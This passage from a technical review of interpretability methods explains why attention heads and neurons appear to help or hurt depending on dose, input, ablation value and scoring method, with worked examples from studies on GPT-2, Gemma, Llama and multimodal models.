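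These ablations also can't do what the dosed swap does, because they put one value into the core on both statements. The two statements then receive opposite doses, as the −2 and +2 in the example do. If $u$ is the dose on the statement being measured and $w$ the dose on the partner that supplies the later unit's replacement activation, the linear model gives

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\,\frac{u + w}{2}$$

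With opposite doses, the second term is zero and the effect equals "own", whichever constant the experimenter chose. Zero or mean ablation of the core would therefore remove the core's influence on a counterweight but never reverse it. For the four neurons in the table, this would remove between 39% (Qwen) and 77% (Gemma) of their harm. These predictions come from the fitted lines and depend on how well the law holds outside its tested range.

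### The measuring patch moves with the dose

The same formula shows why the reversals are hard to interpret. The dosed swap alters the partner's core too, so the activation that the researchers insert into the later unit is different at every dose. In the example, the core's activation on the true statement is 2 higher than on the false one at dose +1, equal at dose 0, and 2 lower at dose −1. A later unit that simply reads the core will show the same reversal in its own activations, so its measured effect will change sign even if the rest of the network responds to it in the same way at every dose.

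If the experimenter instead always inserted the activation from the intact partner run, as in standard activation patching, $w$ would be fixed at +1. The effect with the core fully inverted ($u = -1$) would again be "own", which is negative for all four neurons. The crossings would move to about −1.6 for Gemma, −1.9 for Llama, −3.0 for Mistral and −4.1 for Qwen, so none of the neurons' effects would reverse within the natural range.

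Neither procedure is wrong. With the moving patch, $E$ measures how much the unit helps the altered model tell the two statements apart, a reasonable meaning of "contribution". The fixed patch measures the effect of replacing the unit's current activation with one particular activation. But the claim that these neurons switch from hurting to helping holds only with the moving patch, and nobody has yet experimentally checked the crossing doses calculated for the fixed patch.

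### Released or recruited

There are two accounts of why later units compensate. In the first, backup units are dormant until another unit is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* takes this view because the known IOI backups are much easier to find once the name movers are gone. In the second, which Ahmad and colleagues defend, the later units were already counteracting the core's signal, and removing the core only ends that opposition. Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons are an earlier example of the same idea.

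The shape of the response is the best evidence for deciding between a dormant backup and standing opposition. A dormant backup should stay at its resting value until the core's signal is weak and then rise. The units on the true/false task instead start to change as soon as the dose drops below +1 and keep changing at a nearly constant rate, so standing opposition describes them better.

A unit can have a small effect in the intact model because it is dormant or because its own effect and the core's influence on it nearly cancel. One direction in a Llama attention head (L22.h1.c60) has an own value of +0.003 and a slope of −0.002, which nearly cancel at dose +1, so it looks inactive in the intact model even though the core is already influencing it. A backup's poor ranking before the name movers are removed could have the same cause, so it doesn't prove that the backup was dormant.

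Ahmad and colleagues also found that a later unit's slope tended to be steeper when the core's output vector more closely matched the weights through which that unit reads the stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This makes it less likely that the slopes are a by-product of the procedure, but it is weak evidence against recruitment, because a backup that switches on when the core fails would probably also have to read the core's output. The match with the weights also tracks the size of a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope.

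### The test on the IOI circuit

The two accounts overlap most directly in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues paired each IOI prompt with a copy that had the two names swapped, and varied the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 together by degrees. Seven of ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest. In this experiment the measuring patch came from the unaltered partner run, so the slopes don't depend on a changing patch.

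L11H10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. When the researchers included L10H7 among the dosed heads, the response became nearly straight, and the R² of a linear fit rose from 0.413 to 0.972. L11H10 had apparently been responding to the name movers largely through L10H7.

Here "counterweight" describes how a head's contribution changes as the other name movers' signal varies, not whether the head helps or hurts. Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that at least four of the seven heads (L10H0, L10H2, L10H10 and L11H9) support the right answer in the intact model, and L10H0 is itself a name mover. The other name movers' signal holds these heads' contribution down, so the contribution rises when that signal weakens. A supporter of the backup account could agree with all of this. The dispute is over whether the rise is gradual or sudden, and on this point the results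 for the seven heads support Ahmad and colleagues.

Two known backups, L10H1 and L10H6, had slopes within two standard errors of zero. Yet *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that L10H6 responded clearly to zeroing all three name movers. This difference is some evidence against the claim by Ahmad and colleagues that a single mechanism explains self-repair.

The dose scale may miss what L10H6 responds to. At dose 0, the name movers no longer favour one name over the other, but they still write whatever their outputs on the two prompts have in common. Zero ablation removes that shared part too. A head that responds to the absence of any name-mover output would therefore stay flat on the dose scale and rise under zero ablation. The third name mover, L10H0, could also respond in the dose experiment. Shrinking the output of all three name movers towards zero in steps, and measuring L10H6 at each step,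 would show whether L10H6 changes gradually or switches on.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that it would be true recruitment if a unit had almost no connection to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They say their results don't rule this out.

### How far the law extends

The reversals don't depend on instruction tuning. In the base version of Gemma, L38.n7088 went from −1.02 to +3.79 at dose −7, much as it did in the tuned model. The reversals also don't depend entirely on the swap. The researchers trained a perturbation that pushes the model towards the opposite verdict without swapping activations. Of 31 units that were inactive or harmful in the intact models, 15 became helpful on both kinds of statement under the swap, under the trained perturbation and under the two combined.

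The researchers have tested the law on only two tasks, though, and they tested the larger models on just one of them, at a single answer token. Their choice of units was also limited. In Qwen alone, they marked 6,310 directions with truth-related vocabulary but measured only 22. They point out that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects this selection. Units with no readable vocabulary could behave differently, and so could units that influence later heads only by changing where those heads attend.

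In a model with two core neurons, a slope measured against only one of them can understate how strongly a later unit depends on the whole verdict signal, because the other neuron still carries part of that signal. In Mistral, low doses applied to both neurons together changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from dosing each alone.

Rescaling played a small role in this study, but this may not hold for deletions, because a strong swap adds a large vector and can lengthen the residual stream instead of shortening it. Ahmad and colleagues checked only swaps, and they advise a separate control for rescaling in any experiment that deletes units.

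They also suggest that uncontrolled doses explain why self-repair has looked so noisy. This is plausible on the true/false task, where random donors give doses that swing between the two ends of the scale. But Rushing and Nanda reported noise on ordinary web text, where a passage has no matched partner with the opposite answer, and so no midpoint or dose. To test the explanation there, someone would first have to decide which contrast to measure for each token.

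## How the same unit helps on some inputs and hurts on others

The reversals in the IOI circuit and on the true/false task appeared when an experimenter altered other units. A unit's effect can also change sign in an otherwise intact network when only the prompt changes.

A unit can help on some inputs and hurt on others even if it does exactly the same thing on every prompt. Suppose a classifier labels prompts as "attack" or "harmless", and one of its heads always adds 0.5 to the logit of "attack". The head's effect on the logit difference (correct minus incorrect) is +0.5 on a real attack and −0.5 on a harmless prompt, where "attack" is the wrong answer.

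### Heads that push towards one verdict

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested a classifier that detects prompt injection (text written to manipulate a language model into misbehaving) on about 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. They scored each head by how far its output pushes the verdict towards "injection" and how much it contributes to the residual stream. Then they ablated the six heads with the most influence on correctly detected attacks. The classifier detected 257 fewer attacks but correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. Their table lists this improvement as −50 because it subtracts the count after ablation from the original count.

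The two numbers differ because removing a head's contribution to the winning answer changes the classifier's decision only if that answer's lead is smaller than the contribution. Without the 0.5 from the hypothetical head, the classifier would miss an attack it had detected with a lead of 0.3 but still detect one with a lead of 3. The gains and losses therefore depend on how many prompts of each kind lie near the decision boundary. Raising the threshold for flagging an attack would have much the same effect.

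The reverse experiment fits this picture less well. Removing heads that push towards "harmless" should make the classifier detect more attacks and raise more false alarms. When Bouger and colleagues ablated the six heads with the most influence on correctly passed harmless prompts, the classifier passed 9 fewer harmless prompts, as expected, but it also detected 138 fewer attacks.

Some heads probably help on some inputs and hurt on others because they don't always push in the same direction. On correctly passed harmless prompts, L11H6 pushes towards "injection" on some and towards "harmless" on others, and its average push in each direction is the strongest of any head. Counts of right and wrong verdicts don't show whether a head went from helping to hurting because the right answer changed or because the head's output did.

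### What an average over prompts can hide

Suppose unit A raises the logit difference by 1 on 50 prompts and lowers it by 1 on another 50, while unit B does nothing on any of them:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on each of the first 50 prompts | +1 | 0 |
| Effect on each of the other 50 | −1 | 0 |
| Average effect | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0 |

By their average effects, the two units are identical. Testing more prompts doesn't help, because it only measures the average of zero more precisely. If a share $p$ of the prompts is of the first kind, unit A's average effect is

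$$p \times (+1) + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

A test set with 60% of the first kind of prompt gives an average of +0.2, and one with 40% gives −0.2. The unit is the same in both cases, so the sign of the average depends on how the prompts were chosen.

The standard deviation shows that the effect varies, but not what it varies with. Splitting the prompts by a property known before the ablation, such as the right answer, is a safer way to find out than sorting them by the sign of the measured effect. Sorting by sign produces a "helps" group and a "hurts" group for any unit whose effect varies around zero.

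In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B prompts like "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", in which every answer is one too high. With 16 examples, the model continued the pattern (here with 7) 86% of the time. Six attention heads attend from the last "=" to the earlier answers and together produce the "+1" adjustment. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

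They then tested the same six heads on addition in base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7. If the last digits add up to less than 8, the answer looks the same as in base 10. Otherwise, the model has to adjust one or both digits of the base-10 answer. Each row in this table covers 100 problems:

| Adjustment needed | Example in base 8 | Correct with the heads | Correct without them | Effect of the heads |
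|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60+16=76 | 93 | 100 | −7 |
| both digits | 13+35=50 | 16 | 0 | +16 |
| last digit only | 25+16=43 | 14 | 0 | +14 |

The heads are necessary for every correct adjustment, but they also cause the model's seven mistakes on problems that need no adjustment. If the replacement were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, all seven changes would go in the same direction by chance about once in 64 experiments. The harm is therefore probably real, though much less certain than the benefit.

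Ye and colleagues suggest that the model first adds normally and then applies a shift inferred from the examples, without reliably detecting when the shift is needed. If so, the heads do the same thing on all three kinds of problem, and whether the shift is correct depends on the problem.

The average effect over all 300 problems is +7.7 percentage points. If the last digits were random, 56% of problems would need no adjustment and the average would fall to about +2.6 points. If more than about 68% needed none, the average would be negative and the heads would look harmful.

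### When two sources of information disagree

Some heads pass on information from one particular source, so they help when that source is accurate and hurt when it is misleading.

In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models that take both images and text. They gave the models an image and a question that makes a false assumption about it, such as that it shows an object that isn't there. The models often answered as if the assumption were true, which the researchers count as a hallucination.

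To find the heads responsible for the hallucination, researchers measured how much more probable the hallucinated answer was than the one that matched the image. Then they replaced each head's activation with its activation for a neutral question about the same image. If this made the hallucinated answer less likely, they called the head a driving head; if more likely, a resisting head.

In all five models, zeroing the driving heads on 500 new examples reduced hallucination, and zeroing the resisting heads increased it. Zeroing the same number of random heads changed little. The driving heads had been chosen using questions with false assumptions about objects, but zeroing them also reduced hallucination by 3 to 32 points when the question was wrong about an attribute or a relation. This suggests that these heads pass on whatever the question assumes.

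Most questions make true assumptions, so the same heads should help on ordinary questions. The evidence for this is indirect. Jiang and colleagues built a detector that reads the resisting heads' activations and zeroes the driving heads only when it detects a conflict. The table compares the hallucination rate with and without the driving heads, and the accuracy on ordinary questions with and without the detector:

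| Model | Hallucination, intact | Hallucination, driving heads removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

The detector changes the model only when it finds a conflict, so any loss of accuracy on ordinary questions must come from false alarms, where it removed the driving heads unnecessarily. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 points in LLaVA-7B, so the heads were helping on at least some of those questions. In the two Qwen models, accuracy fell by half a point or less, which is too little to show that the heads' effect reversed.

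The driving heads had about 1.5 times the total influence of the resisting heads, averaged over the models, but the resisting heads' influence was more concentrated. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of their group's total, compared with 14% for the top five driving heads. When the researchers removed equal numbers of both, hallucination often returned to its original level or rose above it. Removing heads from both groups together can therefore make the groups look unimportant even when they have strong opposite effects, just as averaging over prompts can make a single unit look unimportant.

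Researchers had earlier found a similar division in text-only models. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) distinguishes memory heads, which supply facts the model learned in training, from context heads, which supply information from the prompt. It finds both kinds in models from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA2-13B. If a prompt gives newer information than the training data, the context heads should help and the memory heads should hurt. If the prompt contains a false claim, the reverse should hold.

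### Copying wrong examples

An earlier experiment gives only one-sided evidence of such a reversal, though it is sometimes taken to show one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models a series of labelled examples and asked them to label a new text. In some prompts, all the example labels were wrong in a consistent way, such as "sport" after every vegetable. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was on average 28 points less accurate after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones.

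Halawi and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. They chose the five strongest in GPT-J, using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. These "false induction heads" raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, while random sets of five heads favoured neither label on average. Zeroing the five heads reduced the gap between accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% over 14 other datasets. When half of the labels were wrong, the gap shrank by only about 15%.

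A head that copies labels should help when the labels are right, but the measured benefit was very small. Zeroing all of GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.6%, so these heads clearly hurt in that setting. With correct examples, zeroing them lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.5%, a drop smaller than the standard error of either figure.

This could be because GPT-J can often classify the text without copying a label. The heads would then raise the logit of an answer that already has the highest logit, which changes the logit difference but not the accuracy. Measuring the logit difference with correct examples would show whether the heads' effect reverses.

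Larger models don't necessarily show the same pattern. Zeroing the late heads of GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, barely changed its accuracy with wrong examples, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

### Keeping or changing a sentiment

The mechanism is easier to see in a pair of prompts from Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*. They asked GPT-2 to reverse the sentiment of a short text in two ways:

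- "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" should continue with "bad".
- "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is not" should continue with "good".

On the first prompt, head L10H1 puts more than half of its attention on the earlier "good". It copies that word by raising its logit, which hurts because the right answer is "bad". When "not" is already in the prompt, the right answer is "good", so the same copying helps.

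Nguyen and colleagues measured these signs by each head's direct contribution $v \cdot d$, where $v$ is the vector the head writes and $d$ points from the wrong word's vector to the right one's. The two prompts swap the right and wrong words, which reverses $d$. The contribution of a head that writes the same vector on both prompts therefore changes sign.

The head's total effect could differ, but the researchers also intervened on L10H1. On prompts where the model should replace the word with its opposite, they multiplied the information the head takes from the original word by a negative number. This raised the logit difference and made the model choose the right word more often. This result shows that L10H1 influences the answer on these prompts, but there is no matching ablation on the prompts with "not".

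L10H7, the copy-suppression head, has the opposite pattern. It supports the right answer when that answer is "bad", and its support is strongest when the model wrongly ranks "good" higher, as expected from copy suppression. On the prompts with "not", the effects of most of the important heads change sign.

### Neurons that make the model less certain

Some neurons don't promote any particular token, but whether they help depends on the prompt. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small and LLaMA2-7B. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Each of these neurons writes mostly in directions that the final matrix maps close to zero, so it has little direct effect on any logit. But it lengthens the residual stream, so the final rescaling moves all the logits closer together.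 This makes the model less certain but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens.

Suppose the choice is between two tokens and an entropy neuron reduces the gap between their logits from 2.0 to 1.6. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token:

| | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the right token | 0.127 | 0.184 | +0.057 (worse) |
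| The model prefers the wrong token | 2.127 | 1.784 | −0.343 (better) |

The neuron lowers the loss on a wrong prediction by six times as much as it raises the loss on a right one, so it reduces the average loss if the model is wrong on more than about 14% of such prompts. Without the neuron, the model gives its preferred token a probability of 88%. If it were right 88% of the time, it would be wrong on only 12% of prompts, and the neuron would slightly increase the average loss. Such a neuron is therefore useful mainly in a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

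With a full vocabulary, the rule is slightly different. Let the rescaling multiply every logit $z_i$ by $\beta$, and let $y$ be the right token. The loss and its slope are

$$L = -\beta z_y + \log \sum_i e^{\beta z_i}, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\beta} = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The neuron lowers $\beta$, so a small reduction helps if the right token's logit is below the probability-weighted average of all the logits. If the model's first choice is right, its logit is never below that average, so the neuron cannot help. If the first choice is wrong, the neuron usually helps, but it can still hurt when the right token is a close second.

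In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%. Improvements on some tokens could have nearly cancelled harm on others, or the loss could have changed only slightly on every token. Averaging the loss separately for right and wrong predictions would distinguish these two cases. In versions of the model without layer normalization, removing the neurons had almost no effect on the loss, which supports the claim that they work through the rescaling.

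### Neurons with information on both sides of zero

A single neuron can also push in opposite directions on different inputs. Its pre-activation is the weighted sum that enters its nonlinear function. Older networks often set every negative pre-activation to zero, but most current language models use smooth functions that can output small negative values. With the function in Llama 3.1, a pre-activation of 2 becomes about 1.76 and a pre-activation of −1 becomes about −0.27. If the rest of the calculation is the same, the neuron adds a multiple of its output vector in the first case and subtracts a smaller multiple in the second.

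Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use the negative side. In each layer, they chose the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations were furthest from a bell curve and zeroed only their negative values. For comparison, they did the same to the neurons closest to a bell curve. They needed about 40% of those neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to raise its prediction error on ordinary text by the same amount. The table shows Llama's accuracy on four tests:

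| Test | Intact | 1% least bell-shaped | 40% most bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSE (grammar) | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 53.4% | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 82.1% | 74.9% | 67.0% |

The task in TSE is to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so an accuracy of 55.2% is close to guessing. Zeroing the negative values of a random 1% of neurons left accuracy at 84.1%. In another test, Kong and colleagues made negative outputs positive without changing their size. Doing this to the least bell-shaped 2% of neurons damaged the model even more than zeroing those neurons' positive values.

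These results show that a neuron's positive and negative activations both carry information the model needs, but they don't show that any single neuron switches from helping to hurting. Ablating a whole neuron removes both kinds of activation, so the measured effect depends on how often each occurs in the test prompts. Researchers who identify a neuron's function from the texts that activate it most strongly would also miss what it does when its activation is negative.

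The comparison group comes closer to having opposite effects on different tasks. Zeroing its negative values lowered Llama's score on science questions by 15 points but raised its grammar score on TSE by 1.5 points, with a stated margin of error of only 0.1. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern, losing 9 points on the science questions and gaining 2.6 on TSE. In Qwen3 8B, both scores fell. These values seem to have slightly hurt TSE performance in two of the three models, though Kong and colleagues describe grammar as largely intact under this ablation.

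### A weak case from negation

Another study reports that removing the same heads moves a score in opposite directions on two datasets. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, compared how probable GPT-2 small finds a word after a plain sentence opening and after its negated form, such as "can" and "cannot". Their score is

$$\text{NES} = \log P(\text{word after the plain opening}) - \log P(\text{word after the negated opening})$$

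They found a small set of influential heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6, and zeroed them while the model read the negated opening. On their own template sentences, the score rose for all five forms of negation. But on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs, the score fell from 0.762 to 0.755 when they zeroed eight heads.

The fall of 0.007 is less than 1% of the score. Since the plain opening is unaffected, the word became about 0.7% more probable after the negated opening, averaged on the logarithmic scale. Al Mofael and colleagues give no confidence interval for these figures. Ablating random heads left the score flat, but this doesn't show that the average would stay below the original on another 360 pairs.

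Their explanation also conflicts with their own scale. A higher score means weaker sensitivity to negation, so by their definition the ablation made the model worse on the templates and slightly better on xNot360. But they suggest the opposite, that removing the heads helps the model respect negation on the templates and harms it on xNot360.

The scale is questionable because a positive score on sentences about capitals may show that the model has taken the negation into account. "France" should be more probable after "Paris is the capital of" than after "Paris is not the capital of", and that difference gives a positive score. Al Mofael and colleagues count every positive score as a failure, and by that standard GPT-2 fails on 100% of their sentences about capitals.

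The direction of each change doesn't depend on how we interpret the scale, so the study shows that an effect on the templates nearly disappears on other sentences. It is weak evidence that the effect reverses, and it doesn't establish which dataset the heads would help on if it did.

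## How the replacement value and the score change the result

Without changing the prompt or the rest of the network, an experimenter can reverse the sign of a unit's effect by replacing the unit with a different value or by scoring the output differently.

Suppose a unit's activation counts towards the score with a weight of +1. On one prompt the activation is 3, and its average over a dataset is 4. Replacing it with zero lowers the score by 3, so the unit seems to help. Replacing it with the average raises the score by 1, so the unit seems to hurt. With weight $w$, activation $a$ and replacement $r$,

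$$\text{effect} = w\,(a - r)$$

and the sign changes as soon as $r$ passes $a$. Both results are correct. The unit pushes the score up on this prompt, but by less than it usually does.

### Four replacement values

| Ablation | Value inserted | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What changes if the unit writes nothing? | Later layers may never have met a zero there |
| Mean | average over a set of prompts | What does the unit's departure from its average contribute? | The answer depends on the set |
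| Resample | activation on a randomly chosen prompt | Does it matter which prompt the unit responds to? | The value carries information about the wrong prompt |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do if the unit carries no information about the prompt? | Someone has to search for the constant, separately for each task |

Mean ablation replaces a unit's output with its average over a chosen set of inputs, so it removes only what varies within that set. If a head's output carries the signal that a name comes next on every IOI prompt, its average over IOI prompts still contains that signal, whereas its average over ordinary web text mostly doesn't. The average can also be a value that the unit never takes, such as 4 for a unit that is 0 on half the inputs and 8 on the other half.

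The effect measured by resample ablation depends on the donor prompt. In the example above, a donor with an activation of 2 gives an effect of +1, and one with an activation of 6 gives −3. The average effect over the whole dataset is −1, which matches mean ablation only because the score in this example is linear in the activation.

### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model may treat the prompt as if it were a different one, or may receive a contradictory mixture unlike anything in its training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the unit contributed, so they propose optimal ablation, which looks for the replacement with the least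 spoofing.

Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's output on prompt $x$ and $M_a(x)$ its output with the unit set to $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered output is from the original one. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. If everything after the unit were linear and the loss were the squared error, the search would end where it began, because the mean is then the best constant.

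No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Resample ablation, for example, picks a constant at random, and the average loss over several constants can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Since both methods delete all the information the unit had about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from resample ablation to spoofing.

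They measured the damage from each method for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which on this task means noising with ABC prompts:

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median unit) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
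| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By their argument, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing the median unit comes from giving the later layers misleading input. But this depends on what counts as the unit's contribution. A constant chosen for IOI prompts can keep supplying whatever the unit supplies on every IOI prompt, such as the signal that a name comes next. Optimal ablation excludes that part from the unit's measured contribution, because it carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. Zero ablation removes that part, so the measured damage includes its loss. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore reflect a real contribution that the unit makes in the same way on every prompt.

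### A head that seems to drive a feature under one method only

The choice of method can decide whether an experimenter finds a mechanism at all. In a spare-time experiment described on a web forum in 2026, the experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands, on layer 12 of the open model Gemma-2-2B. One of these directions, or features, responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find the head behind it, the experimenter ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences in which a token recurs. The feature's activation changed as follows:

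| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head seems to under mean ablation. The experimenter concluded that the apparent circuit was an artifact of zero ablation, since the model doesn't normally encounter a zero output and setting one can have unpredictable effects.

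The mean-ablation result is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the averages came from the same kind of sequences as the test, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals the repetition each time, its average output contains that signal too. And if the feature responds linearly to the head, the average change under mean ablation is exactly zero however much the head contributes, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Averaging over text without repetitions would test the claim better.

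The method leaves some connections visible. When the experimenter ablated head 6, a different feature, which responds to repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods. That can happen because features are inactive below a threshold, so their response isn't linear throughout. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and the experimenter considers the exact effect sizes provisional.

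### Patching measures a contrast and ablation a level

Patching and zero ablation can disagree for a similar reason. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyzed an idealized network in which several units, which he calls carriers, each add a contribution to a single readout. The network answers "A" if the readout is positive and "B" if it is negative. Let $c(x)$ be one carrier's contribution on input $x$. Then

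$$\text{patching from } A \text{ into } B \text{ changes the readout by } \; c(A) - c(B)$$

$$\text{ablating on } B \text{ changes the readout by } \; -c(B)$$

The effect of patching a unit depends on how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on the size of its contribution on one input. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. For example, if a unit contributes 3 to the readout on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but ablating it changes the readout by 3.

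The reverse can happen when carriers are redundant. Suppose two carriers each contribute +1 on input A and −1 on input B, and the network adds a constant bias of 0.5. On A the readout is 2.5. On B there are four cases:

| Run on input B | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Bias | Readout | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | B (right) |
| Carrier 1 patched from A | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | A (wrong) |
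| Carrier 1 ablated | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | B (right) |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | A (wrong) |

Patching either carrier flips the answer, but ablating either one doesn't. Patching moves the readout twice as far as ablating because it replaces −1 with +1 instead of with 0. An experimenter would therefore call each carrier decisive after only patching, or dispensable after only ablating. This pattern resembles self-repair, although neither carrier responds to the other.

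Ablating both carriers leaves the readout at 0.5 on both inputs, so the network always answers "A", which is right on A and wrong on B. With a bias of −0.5 instead, the same ablation would leave B right and make A wrong. The bias, a constant elsewhere in the network, therefore determines which input the carriers seem to matter for. Khemais proves that removing a set of carriers moves both readouts to the average of the two originals exactly when the removed contributions sum to zero over the two inputs and nothing that remains distinguishes the inputs.

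Khemais presents patching and ablation as operations on different objects, because patching overwrites an activation while his ablation edits the network's weights. But he also proves that, for a single component, editing the weights gives the same values everywhere in the network as removing the same part of its activation during the run. The disagreement in the table therefore comes from the inserted value.

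The formulas are exact only if each carrier's contribution stays the same when another is removed. This assumption usually fails in a transformer, because ablating a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and compared 39 ablations. The more an ablation changed the MLP's response, the worse the idealized model predicted the result, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 ablations, a clean threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it disappeared when he added the other 25. He did observe the predicted disagreement between patching and ablation in a trained network. Patching at one site pushed the output beyond that of the donor prompt, while ablating the same site left most answers correct.

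### Activations the network never produces

A replacement value that the unit takes on real prompts can still form an abnormal combination with the values of other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values all lie within a circle of radius 1. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Patching the first number from the first input into the run on the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that patching single coordinates can move activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. In experiments on real models, three common methods also moved activations away from their natural distribution.

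Moving an activation outside the region it occupies on natural inputs is often harmless. If the next layer's weights map the change to zero, that layer's output stays the same. The danger is a hidden pathway, Grant and colleagues' term for a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once an intervention activates it.

Their example is a small circuit with three hidden units, which chooses class A if the sum of their activations is above zero. There are two natural inputs of each class. On the A inputs, either unit 1 or unit 2 is active. On the B inputs, none is. Unit 3 is silent on all four. Now add to each B input the average A input minus the average B input, a common way to push a representation from one class to another:

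| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The intervention makes the circuit choose A on both B inputs. On the first, it works through unit 3, which plays no part in any natural decision. On the second, it works through unit 1, as on a natural A input. The output alone doesn't show which unit the intervention worked through.

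### The dispute over subspace patching

Hidden pathways are the subject of a dispute over subspace patching, in which an experimenter patches only one direction of an activation vector. Let $h$ be the vector in the run being changed, $h'$ the vector from the donor run and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Experimenters often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that, when patched, changes the model's answer in the intended way.

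Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units. The hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

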